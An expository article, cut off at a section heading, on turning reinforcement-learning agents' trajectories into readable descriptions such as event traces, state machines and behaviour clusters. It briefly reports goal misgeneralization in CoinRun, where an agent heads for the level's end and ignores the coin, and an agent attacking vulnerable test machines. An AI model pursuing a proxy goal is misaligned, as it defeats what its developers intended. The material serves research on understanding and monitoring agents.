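# Extracting readable descriptions of behaviour from the trajectories of reinforcement-learning agents

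## What is extracted, and from what

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the program's surroundings change and it receives a number rating the immediate outcome. Over many attempts, it learns to act so that the total of these numbers is as high as possible. Such programs play computer games, move robot arms and steer simulated cars.

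Training a reinforcement-learning agent produces a neural network, which holds what the agent learned, and a record of what the agent encountered and did, which can run to many thousands of steps. Both are hard to read. Researchers have developed several ways to condense the record into a short description, such as a division of each attempt into stages, a diagram of boxes and arrows, or a list of which events come before others. A short description that represents many attempts is called a *behavioural abstraction*.

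### Agents, policies and trajectories

The *agent* is the learner, and its *environment* is the world it acts in. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the vocabulary with a hiker in a forest. A *state* is a configuration of the world at one moment, including where the hiker stands, how far away the stream is, and whether a storm is coming. An *action* is a choice open to the hiker, such as a step north. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. If the task is to find the stream, the reward might rise as the hiker approaches it. In many tasks the agent receives only an *observation* of part of the state, just as the hiker sees only the nearest trees.

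*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) models the reinforcement-learning set-up as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, R, p⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and p gives the probability of each possible next state, given s and a. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

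The *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state, π(a | s), and the agent draws its action from these probabilities. During learning, the agent searches for a policy with a high expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

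An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, such as one game or one walk to the stream. Its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states (or observations) and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to write summaries of agents, also records the rewards and pools many trajectories from one policy into an "experience buffer". Most extraction methods start from a pool like this. The pool contains only the states the agent met, which are far fewer than the policy covers, since a policy specifies how to act in every state the agent could encounter.

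### Why the network cannot simply be read

In a very small world, a policy can be a table with one row per state. When the states are screen images or the positions of a robot's joints, a table would be too large, so developers use a neural network instead. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that training adjusts billions of internal connections, or weights, until the network masters the task, and that the designers choose the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result. The weights are stored as numbers, with no labels for the behaviours they produce, such as avoiding lava.

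Researchers can work out part of what the numbers in an agent's network do by examining them by hand. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's hidden state, the working memory that its network carries from one moment to the next, has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers could attach a meaning to 75 channels but found no pattern in the other 21, even though the board was just ten squares by ten and several earlier studies had examined the same type of network. Studying what an agent does usually takes less work than studying its weights, and it is still possible when the weights are unavailable.

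### Phases, strategies, state machines and hierarchies

Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers sorts explanations by their target: the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Behavioural abstractions explain the policy or a sequence, and they make up a fairly small part of the field. Of the 34 works in the survey that replace an opaque policy with a readable substitute, half use decision trees, which select an action through a series of questions about features of the state, and only nine use graphs. Decision trees are good at matching actions to states but much less useful for understanding how an episode unfolds.

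A *phase* is a stretch of consecutive steps within an episode that a method treats as one kind of behaviour. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) built a small grid world with two goals and a lava obstacle, and cut the trajectories into pieces that they could label as exploring, crossing the lava or approaching the goal. They criticise earlier work for tracing an agent's decisions to entire trajectories, as if each contained only one behaviour.

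A *strategy* is a pattern of events that describes a whole episode and recurs across episodes, whereas a phase covers only part of an episode. *From Data to Concepts via Wiring Diagrams* (Lo and Jafari, 2025) has a maze game that the player can win either by opening a door or by picking up a coin. These are two strategies, and a single win shows only one of them. Two strategies can share phases, since players using either one may start by wandering about.

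A state machine adds branching and repetition. It has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Each of these states summarises the current stage of the behaviour, and may stand for thousands of different states of the environment. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, the machine's states are modes of a task, such as reach, grasp and align, and its arrows are the changes from one mode to another. An arrow from "grasp" back to "reach" easily describes a robot that misses its grip and has to reach again, which would be awkward to describe with a list of phases in a fixed order. A *policy graph* is similar, and its arrows carry the probability of each transition.

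The last kind of output is a hierarchy in which some concepts are more general than others. Lo and Jafari use the example of "buying coffee", in which a person enters a coffee shop, pays, receives the coffee and leaves, in a partly fixed order. "Visiting a coffee shop" might require only that the person enters and later leaves. Every purchase is also a visit, so the visit is the more general concept. Formally, they treat each concept G as a set R(G) of ordered pairs, one for each requirement that one event come before another. Concept G₂ is more general than G₁ when R(G₂) is contained in R(G₁), meaning that G₁ includes every requirement of G₂.

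Abel uses "hierarchy" differently, to mean levels of detail. The hiker can think in terms of single steps or in terms of crossing the bridge, which is made up of steps and is not a more general kind of step. Abel's abstractions are also meant for the agent, to help it learn and plan faster, and they don't have to make sense to a person.

### What people want them for

Debugging is the most obvious use. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 runs of an agent that tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, and built a state machine from them. A language model drives this agent, but its records alternate between observations and actions, as a reinforcement-learning agent's do. The state machine showed that after the agent looked up information about users, it often went on to issue a malformed command. A developer who saw this in one run might dismiss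 it as a slip, but the pattern across 20 runs shows that it is a habit and where to start looking for the cause.

People also want to compare agents, but scores show only which agent performs better, not how their behaviour differs. Admoni and colleagues trained two agents to find a key and unlock a door. One could see a window of seven by seven squares and succeeded in 93% of episodes, while the other could see only three by three and succeeded in 77%. According to the written summaries, the agent with the wider view turns towards the nearest key or door. The other moves ahead until it meets an obstacle, follows the right-hand wall and reacts only to things close by.

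Predicting failure is the most ambitious of these aims, because the description has to hold for episodes that nobody has recorded yet. If a state machine contains a loop that successful runs seldom enter, a monitor could raise an alarm when a live run enters it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues name failure loops and runtime monitoring among the uses of their machines, but they demonstrate only explanation and passing a strategy on to a weaker model.

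### Faithful to what?

All of this depends on the description being true, because a developer who trusts a false one will fix the wrong thing. The usual word for truth here is *faithfulness*, but its meaning is unclear. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as how closely an explanation reflects the agent's true policy or behaviour, which are different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their diagnosis is that the general demand for accuracy leaves choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model. They study explanations of single predictions, not of long stretches of behaviour, but the diagnosis seems to carry over. A behavioural abstraction can make a claim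 about at least three different things.

A description of behaviour can be a claim about the recorded data. For example, Admoni and colleagues had 50 recorded episodes of an agent described as turning towards the nearest key or door. Anyone could check whether that description holds for those episodes by counting how often the agent does so. They warn that a language model may produce a fluent and plausible description that does not match the agent at all.

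A description can be a claim about how the policy behaves in situations that the records do not contain. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right in training. "The agent goes to the coin" and "the agent goes to the end of the level" are therefore both true of every successful training episode. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. One description had been wrong about the policy even during training, but the training records could not have shown which. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour and finds that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.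 Scattered coins would also have helped a reader of the records, because the two descriptions would no longer have fitted the same episodes.

A description can also be a claim about the mechanism inside the network, such as "The agent works out a route for the box before pushing it." In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such routes inside a Sokoban agent and confirmed, by intervening on them, that they affect what the agent does. Trajectories alone could not have supported that conclusion, because a lookup table that stored the agent's move for every board would produce the same trajectories without planning.

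Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish behaviour from mechanism in driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. An observer can check whether the written reasoning is consistent with the scene and the steering. To be mechanistically faithful, the reasoning must also produce the steering, so that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" makes the car turn right. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because the model may compute its steering without using the text. A state machine that an outsider fits to an agent's trajectories is even weaker evidence of mechanism, because the driving model at least generated its own reasoning, whereas the agent never had the state machine.

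### A maze with a key and an explosive

A small game from Lo and Jafari, who trained an agent to play it, shows the difficulty of choosing a description. The player has to collect a key and an explosive from different places in a maze. A rock blocks the way to a door, and the player wins by removing the rock with the explosive and opening the door with the key.

Write K for collecting the key, X for collecting the explosive, R for blowing up the rock and D for opening the door. These four letters are an *event alphabet*, a finite set of symbols for the events of interest, and a trajectory rewritten in such symbols is a *trace*. The walking and the wrong turns disappear, and a winning episode shrinks to four letters, however long it took. Three winning traces occur:

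- KXRD: key, explosive, rock, door
- XKRD: explosive, key, rock, door
- XRKD: explosive, rock, key, door

One short description should cover all three traces, but the obvious candidates fail. Treating KXRD as the standard way to win wrongly makes the other two traces look like mistakes. A list of all three is accurate but only repeats the data, and with ten events instead of four it could run to thousands of lines. The set {K, X, R, D} is short and fits every win, but it also fits the other 21 orders of the four letters, including DRXK, in which the player opens the door before picking anything up. A division into two phases, gathering things and then using them, doesn't fit XRKD, where the player fetches the key after blowing up the rock.

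A better description would fit the three winning orders, exclude the impossible ones, and be short enough to understand at a glance. What form should it have, and how could a program find it from the traces alone, without being given the rules of the maze?

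## Choosing the events: from raw trajectories to symbols

Writing the maze traces required deciding that picking up the key was an event and that a wrong turn was not. Every method that works on traces depends on this kind of choice, because a state machine or an ordering can contain only symbols from the event alphabet. If the alphabet has no symbol for bumping into a wall, the result can't show that behaviour, even if the agent does it in every episode. The result will still look complete, so a reader has no way of noticing the gap.

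The alphabet has to be small enough for patterns to repeat across traces and large enough to represent the behaviour that matters. If every square of a maze had its own symbol, two episodes with the same strategy could produce traces with almost nothing in common, making the shared strategy hard to see.

### Writing the list by hand

The simplest approach is for someone who knows the task to list the events. For the maze, Lo and Jafari listed ten. Four are the familiar K, X, R and D. The others are a failed attempt to use the key, a failed attempt to use the explosive, ending the episode without the key, ending it without the explosive, winning, and not winning. A program deleted everything else from each episode and wrote the listed events as symbols. This gave 284 traces, 80 from wins and 204 from losses, all recorded while the agent was still learning. The version of the game with a coin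 needed two more events, collecting the coin and winning by collecting it.

A handwritten alphabet has the advantage that each symbol has a plain meaning, but the list reflects its author's idea of what the game is about. All of these events concern the two objects, the obstacles and prizes, or the final result. None records time or position, so the symbols don't capture aimless wandering.

### Labelling the steps between milestones

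A trace leaves out the steps between events, but an older approach uses events to label those steps too. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) had an expert define *milestones*, notable accomplishments or turning points in an episode. Each milestone has a small classifier that compares two consecutive states and returns yes or no. The program then labels every step with the next milestone the agent reaches, on the assumption that everything the agent does before a milestone is part of reaching it.

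Acharya and colleagues tested their method in an eight-by-eight grid with a goal, three fuel pods and an adversary that chases the agent. The milestones were reaching a pod, reaching the goal and getting caught. For pods, the label also depends on where the pod lies at that moment, so "heading for the pod closest to the agent" can turn into "heading for the pod closest to the goal" partway through a walk. They call the seven resulting labels strategies, though each covers a stretch of steps and is closer to a phase.

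They then trained a decision tree to predict the label from 132 features of the state, such as the distance between the adversary and the goal. On successful episodes the tree was right 78% of the time, but it mostly missed the rare labels. Its *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones, was only 44%. Acharya and colleagues thought this might mean they needed more data or different milestones.

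Another weakness of labelling in hindsight is that the label records where the agent went next, which is often but not always where it was heading. If an agent running for the goal happens to cross a fuel pod, every step up to the pod is labelled "heading for fuel". An expert also still has to write the classifiers. Acharya and colleagues hoped that future work could derive milestones from the reward function instead.

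### Reusing names that the records already contain

Some records already contain names that can serve as symbols. Many agents built on language models act by calling tools, which are named functions such as one that looks up a flight reservation. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns such records into traces by applying fixed rules in order of priority. If a message contains a tool call, the tool's name becomes the symbol. Otherwise, the program looks for a tag that names an action, and then for a command inside a block of code. If it finds none of these, the symbol is the sender's role and the type of content, for example "user, text".

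Across twelve datasets the rules gave alphabets of between 6 and 42 symbols. The smallest came from an agent that operates phone apps, with symbols such as click and scroll, and the largest from a telecoms help desk with tools for network faults, SIM cards and billing. The size of the alphabet determines the size of the automaton that Cho and colleagues build, which has exactly one state per symbol plus a starting state. For an airline's customer-service agent, a coarse alphabet of 5 symbols gives a machine with two visible loops, one of repeated tool calls and one of conversation with the customer. An alphabet of 17 symbols separates the tool calls by tool. Both machines are correct, but only the larger one could show that the agent keeps calling the tool that looks up reservations. Even that machine couldn't show whether the agent asks for the same reservation each time, because the symbol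 is only the tool's name.

How much does the level of detail affect the results? Cho and colleagues tried four levels, the coarsest of which records only who sent each message. In the two datasets for which they give full figures, the three finer levels turned out to be identical, so the informative comparison is between the coarsest level and the rest. They measured two things:

- *Replay fitness* is the share of a trace's symbols that the automaton can consume before it gets stuck.
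- *AUROC*, here, is the chance that a failed run, picked at random, gets a higher risk score than a successful run picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset (both of coding agents) | Level of detail | Symbols | Replay fitness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | sender only | 4 | 1.000 | 0.688 |
| SWE-smith | finer levels | 9 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| SWE-agent | sender only | 2 | 1.000 | 0.663 |
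| SWE-agent | finer levels | 18 | 0.999 | 0.659 |

The default level predicted failure at least as well as the coarsest level on ten of the twelve datasets. The difference in AUROC was below 0.05 on all but four datasets. On those four, the coarsest level had left three symbols or fewer, and the default level's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.20 higher. Cho and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to the choice of alphabet.

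That seems right for failure prediction, but it doesn't hold for description. With two symbols, the SWE-agent automaton replays every trace perfectly and predicts failure as well as the 18-symbol version, yet a reader learns from it only that two parties send messages. High replay fitness is easy to get with a tiny alphabet because a trace has so few ways to deviate. Neither replay fitness nor failure-prediction performance measures whether the alphabet includes the behaviour a developer cares about.

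An alphabet can also include the outcome being predicted. In the phone dataset, two of the six symbols, "complete" and "incomplete", record whether the agent finished the task. Predicting failure from those traces is trivial (AUROC 1.000), so Cho and colleagues leave the dataset out of their main results.

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same trace every time, but someone who knows each dataset has to write them. Cho and colleagues limit their method to agents with structured tool calls, which most reinforcement-learning agents don't make. A maze agent's record contains actions like "left" and "up", but a person still has to define which change in the state counts as "collected the key". A robot's record may contain only joint angles and motor commands.

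### Having a language model write the alphabet

The records may also be free text, where the same event can be worded in many ways. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a booking assistant that might ask for a reservation code, a booking reference or a confirmation number. A program that compares wording would count these as three activities, although they are the same one. Process mining, the field that reconstructs business procedures from computer logs, has long had the same problem with logs that are too fine-grained. The paper's solution is to have a language model read all the conversations, write one shared list of activities and label every turn from that list.

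The hacking study by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues splits this job into three stages:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads batches of steps from all the runs and suggests categories. An action gets a category and sometimes a target. An observation gets a two-part label for how useful the output was and what it concerned, such as "exploitable, file" or "error, none".
2. **Merge.** Different batches produce different names for the same thing, so the model receives the full list of categories and combines those with similar meanings.
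3. **Assign.** The model goes through each run again and gives every step a pair of labels from the merged list, one for the action and one for the observation. If its output is malformed, the program asks again.

An automaton-learning program uses the pairs as symbols to build its state machine. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did this for 12 vulnerable machines with 20 runs on each. They note that proposing categories takes a powerful model but a smaller one can assign them, so adding new runs later takes fairly little compute.

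The merging stage probably matters most. If the model merges too little, it splits a single habit across several symbols, which makes the habit look rare. If it merges too much, it puts different behaviours under one symbol, and no later step can separate them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call their alphabet stable, but they don't report rerunning the three stages and comparing the results. Two runs on identical records might well produce different alphabets, and therefore different state machines.

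Labels like "exploitable" have a subtler problem. In one scenario, the agent runs a command that lists its permissions, and the output shows that it can take over the machine immediately. The labelling model marks this observation as exploitable, but in 70% of cases the agent does something else first. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe this as an inefficient choice by an agent that should know better. That may be true, but the label records what the labelling model detected in the output and isn't evidence that the agent detected it too.

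### Keeping the events that go with winning

Whoever or whatever writes the alphabet, it will often be too long for the next step. The search that Lo and Jafari run over possible orderings could handle at most five events on a personal computer, and they had ten in one game and twelve in the other. To shorten the list they gave each ordered pair of events a relevance score:

R_ij = (W_ij / N_W) / (L_ij / N_L)

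N_W is the number of winning episodes, and W_ij is the number of those in which every occurrence of event i comes before every occurrence of event j. N_L and L_ij are the same counts for losing episodes. The score is the fraction of winning episodes in which i precedes j, divided by the same fraction for losing episodes. If the order never occurs in a losing episode, the score is infinite.

Suppose, with invented counts, that the maze agent wins 100 episodes and loses 200:

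| Order | Wins with this order | Losses with this order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| explosive before rock (X before R) | 100 | 50 | 1.00 / 0.25 = 4 |
| key before rock (K before R) | 60 | 20 | 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 |
| explosive before door (X before D) | 100 | 0 | infinite |

As the middle row shows, the score measures how well an order separates wins from losses, not whether winning requires that order. An agent must fetch the explosive before blowing up the rock to win, but fetching the key before blowing up the rock is optional, as the winning trace XRKD shows. The optional order still scores higher because agents that fetch the key and blow up the rock early seldom go on to lose.

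In the real data, Lo and Jafari kept every event that appeared in a pair with an infinite score. That left 6 of the 10 events in the first game and 9 of the 12 in the second. They say the score helped only somewhat in the first game and less in the second.

The lists of pairs suggest why. In the first game, nine pairs scored infinity, and all nine end in either opening the door or winning. Opening the door wins the game, so neither event occurs in a losing episode and the denominator is always zero. Any event that comes before the door in a win therefore passes the test automatically, including failed attempts to use the key. The second game has the same problem, since all twenty of its infinite pairs end in the door, the coin or one of the two kinds of win. As with the phone dataset, some events in the alphabet simply restate the outcome. A stricter version could leave out events that occur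 only in wins and rank the remaining pairs by their finite scores.

Lo and Jafari did the rest by hand. They removed the winning events, which always follow the door or the coin and so add no information. They also removed failed uses of the key and, in the second game, "key not collected", because these don't change anything in the game world. That left K, X, R and D for the first game and the same four plus the coin for the second. These events were enough to recover the winning strategies.

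Removing the failed key attempts makes sense if the aim is to find out how the game can be won, but less sense if the aim is to describe the agent. The rules of the maze force every winner to collect the explosive before using it, so finding that order in the traces reveals little about this agent in particular. The rules didn't require the agent to fumble with the key, yet this behaviour was removed with the "non-events".

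### When is it safe to ignore a difference?

So far, decisions about what to merge or drop have relied on judgement or a rough score. Reinforcement-learning theory has a more exact criterion for states. It is also relevant to events, because many events are changes in a yes-or-no fact about the state. For example, K occurs when "the player has the key" changes from false to true. Choosing which facts to keep therefore determines much of the alphabet.

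A *state abstraction* is a rule that puts many states into one group and treats them as the same. The first of three requirements that Abel sets for any abstraction is that near-optimal behaviour must still be possible after the grouping. To check this, we need the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if their values nearly agree for every action:

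max over a of |Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number that the designer chooses. Exact equality would be too strict, since even a step to the next square changes the values slightly. In the maze, two states that differ only in the colour of the walls have the same action values and can be merged. Two states that differ in whether the player holds the key should stay separate, because walking to the door has a much higher value with the key.

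*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel et al., 2017) bounds the loss from merging states. An agent that sees only the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected return, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. If ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss at γ = 0.9 is at most 2, out of a best possible return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the best possible return is 100.

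*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses this criterion to choose facts automatically. In the paper, a *concept* is a yes-or-no fact about the state. A person or a language model supplies a bank of candidate concepts, and the aim is to pick a fixed number of them that an agent can act on without seeing anything else.

Their smallest example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 in odd states and nothing in even ones. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can stay on odd states and move off even ones, which earns 9.5 on average. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by three", it can't tell state 1 from states 2 and 4. It has to move in all three, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay, and it earns 9.1.

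For larger problems, Raman and colleagues record episodes from a trained agent and estimate the action values with a neural network. For every pair of recorded states, they compute the largest difference in value over all actions. An optimisation program then picks the concepts that minimise the total difference between states that the agent can no longer tell apart. The concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the trained agent chooses different actions, but the program lowers this target if no set of concepts can meet it. Raman and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure makes the worst remaining difference as small as possible. The version they ran differs from the proven one by adding the 75% requirement and dropping a constraint that the proof uses, because the constraint hurt performance in one of the games.

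They tested the method in five environments, letting it select a quarter of the concepts in each bank, and trained a new agent on the selected concepts. When the concepts were perfectly accurate, this agent did poorly in Pong but in the other four environments earned more reward than agents trained on concepts chosen in three simpler ways. Its margin over the best alternative was 159% in CartPole (balancing a pole), 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid (a grid world with a key and a door) and 5% in the video game Boxing. When a network recognised the concepts, with some errors, the method matched or beat the alternatives in all four environments tested, including Pong. The method's concepts also made human corrections more useful. When a simulated person corrected half of the concepts during play, the agent's lead over the alternatives was 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole,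 but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

Raman and colleagues also compared their method with human choices on a collection of bird photographs. Earlier researchers had picked 112 of its 312 candidate concepts by hand. The method picked the same 112, but so did choosing the concepts that vary most across the photographs, so the match doesn't show that the method is better than this simpler rule. With only 80 concepts, the method came within 0.6% of the performance of the full set.

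A concept that helps an agent act can be a poor event for a readable trace. In MiniGrid, the method kept 11 of 44 candidate concepts, and on average three of these concerned the direction the agent was facing. They are sensible choices for acting, since an agent can't steer without knowing its direction, but a trace with a symbol for every turn would be almost as long as the trajectory.

The criterion also preserves reward, but it can discard information needed to describe the agent. Suppose an agent goes left around a pillar when the walls are red and right when they are blue, and both routes are equally long. Wall colour does not affect the action values, so the theory allows red and blue rooms to be merged, and merging them removes the habit from the description. The requirement to separate states in which the agent acts differently would help to preserve the habit, but only if the bank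 includes wall colour.

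## Clustering steps, segments and whole episodes

Someone who writes an event alphabet has to decide in advance what counts as an event. With clustering, a program first sorts the recorded behaviour into groups of similar items, and a person then works out what each group means. If the agent often bumps into walls, and the bumps look different enough from everything else, they should form their own group even if nobody suspected them beforehand.

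Whether clustering puts two pieces of behaviour in the same group depends on three choices: what to group (single steps, segments of an episode or whole episodes), how to measure the distance between two items, and how many groups to form. Changing any of them can change the description of the agent, even when the records stay the same.

### Three common algorithms

To use *k-means*, a researcher first chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every point gets a group, even if it resembles no other point. The points must be lists of numbers of equal length, so the researcher has to convert episodes of different lengths first.

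*DBSCAN* groups points that lie in dense regions. The researcher sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and any point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours. The remaining points count as noise and belong to no cluster. The researcher doesn't set the number of clusters, but the radius strongly affects it.

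*Agglomerative clustering* starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height. A lower cut gives more, smaller groups.

### What makes two episodes similar?

All three algorithms need a measure of distance between traces, and the choice of measure matters for the maze's winning traces, KXRD, XKRD and XRKD. One simple measure compares how often each event occurs. It gives a distance of zero between all three, because each contains the same four events once. Another counts the pairs of events that two traces have in opposite orders, which gives a distance of one between KXRD and XKRD and two between KXRD and XRKD.

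*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) uses a third method, adapted from the Sequence Graph Transform. For every ordered pair of symbols (u, v), the program finds each place where u comes before v and averages the value e^(−κd), where d is the number of steps between the two symbols and κ sets how quickly the association fades with distance. With κ = 1, the trace KXRD scores 0.37 for "K then X", 0.14 for "K then R" and 0 for "X then K". Each trace becomes a list of such scores, and the distance between two traces is the straight-line distance between their lists.

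| Measure | KXRD and XKRD | XKRD and XRKD | KXRD and XRKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in event counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs in opposite order | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sequence Graph Transform (simplified, κ = 1) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The three traces have the same event counts, so comparing counts puts them all in one group, as a single way to win. Counting the pairs of events that occur in opposite orders places XKRD exactly halfway between the other two traces, so a program that must form two groups has to break the tie arbitrarily. The Sequence Graph Transform groups KXRD with XKRD, because both end with the rock and then the door in quick succession, and leaves XRKD by itself. A natural interpretation is that the player in the first group gathers everything before using any of it. None of these three results is wrong. If the distance compared the player's positions on the map instead, two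 KXRD episodes that used different corridors could easily end up further apart than a KXRD episode and an XKRD one.

Sequeira and colleagues applied their measure to battles in the video game StarCraft II, using traces from a handwritten expert program and a trained reinforcement-learning agent. They applied the Sequence Graph Transform only to what the agent did. For the conditions it faced, such as the size of the forces, they used discounted counts, in which each condition adds γ^t for every time step t at which it holds. Early occurrences therefore count more than late ones when γ is below 1. In preliminary experiments, this combination gave better separated and more meaningful clusters than applying the transform to everything. Because a person has to judge whether clusters are meaningful, the researchers' view of a good clustering had already influenced the distance measure.

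### Finding behaviours within an episode

Grouping whole episodes can't show an agent changing its behaviour partway through. Rishav and colleagues, who built the grid world with two goals and a lava obstacle, therefore group short stretches of play. Their method needs neither an event alphabet nor rewards, only recorded states and actions. It has four stages:

1. **Encode.** A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads the states and actions up to step t and produces a list of numbers z_t that summarises them. A mask hides everything after step t.
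2. **Replace with a code.** The program replaces z_t with the closest entry in a *codebook*, a fixed number of such lists that it learns during training. The trajectory becomes a sequence of codes, rather like a trace whose symbols don't have names yet.
3. **Predict.** A second network tries to predict the coming states from the codes. Its errors train the whole system, together with a penalty for the gap between each z_t and its code. The codes therefore have to retain information about what happens next.
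4. **Group the codes.** Each z_t depends on the preceding steps, so the same behaviour can get different codes after slightly different histories. The last stage merges codes that belong together.

To merge them, the program builds a graph with one node for each code. The link from code i to code j has this weight:

w_ij = Count(c_i → c_j) + λ‖c_i − c_j‖²

The first term is how often code j follows code i in the data. The second, weighted by λ, is meant to keep similar codes together, but the formula printed in the 2025 preprint does the opposite. It adds the squared distance between two codes, which strengthens the link between dissimilar ones. This may just be an error in the text, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the formula should check it against the public code.

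The program then cuts the graph where the links are weak, using *spectral clustering*. It adds the weights in both directions between each pair of nodes to get a similarity matrix S, and computes L = D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total similarity. If the graph had three unconnected pieces, three of L's eigenvalues would be zero. If weak links join the pieces, three eigenvalues are still close to zero and the next is clearly larger. The program therefore finds the largest jump between successive eigenvalues, uses the number of eigenvalues before it as the number of clusters, and runs k-means on coordinates computed from L.

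Rishav and colleagues tested this on their lava grid, on HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) and on Seaquest (a video game about a submarine). The recordings came from partly trained agents that had reached at most a third of the best performance.

| | Lava grid | HalfCheetah | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence (steps) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Codes in the codebook | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| λ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
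| Clusters found | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Examples | crossing lava; stuck at a wall | leaping forward; falling and recovering | filling up with oxygen; moving left |

Many of these clusters are easy to recognise, and the label changes within an episode as the behaviour does. Others are less convincing. Five of the twelve clusters in the lava grid are kinds of exploration, and three of the ten in Seaquest are all named "exploration variety". Rishav and colleagues attribute this to the half-trained agents, which still explored a lot. One HalfCheetah cluster contains the initial states of sequences, so it reflects where a recording starts more than a way of moving.

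The merging stage also changed little in the lava grid. With 16 codes and 12 clusters, at least eight clusters must consist of a single code, so the codebook largely determined the behaviours. Codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries reconstructed the states about equally well, and the researchers chose 16 because the larger codebooks left more entries unused. They also tuned λ to get clusters that people could interpret. For the lava grid, they chose the value that gave the most clusters and the most distinct ones. The method picks the number of clusters automatically from the jump in the eigenvalues, but only after a person has set λ.

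The clusters then serve to explain single actions. Rishav and colleagues train one policy on the whole dataset, and for each cluster k they train a small model M_k that imitates only the behaviour in that cluster. To explain an action, they ask which M_k comes closest to the policy's choice in the same state. For continuous actions such as motor forces, closest means the smallest mean squared error. For a choice among C discrete actions, it means the smallest cross-entropy between the policy's probabilities p_a and the model's probabilities p_k:

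−Σ p_a,j log p_k,j, summed over the actions j = 1, …, C

In an invented example, the policy goes forward with probability 0.8 and turns left or right with probability 0.1 each. An "approaching the goal" model gives the same actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a "stuck at a wall" model gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The first model has the lower cross-entropy (0.68, compared with 1.47), so the explanation is "approaching the goal".

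A resemblance between M_k's prediction and the policy's action can't establish where the policy learned that action, although Rishav and colleagues present attribution as a way to find this out. Several behaviours may include going forward, and the policy could have learned the action from any of them. Each M_k was also trained only on its own cluster, so in a state unlike those in the cluster its prediction may be close to the policy's by chance. A more direct test would be to remove a cluster from the training data, retrain the policy and check whether the action changes.

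The preprint supports its attributions with illustrated examples rather than accuracy figures. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2025), Rishav and colleagues cover four environments and report that the method beat trajectory-level alternatives in fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* describes how trajectory-level methods attribute a decision to clusters of whole trajectories from the training data. The comparison is good evidence that segments are a better unit of explanation than episodes, but it doesn't show whether twelve behaviours describe the lava grid better than six would.

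### Clustering the network's own signals

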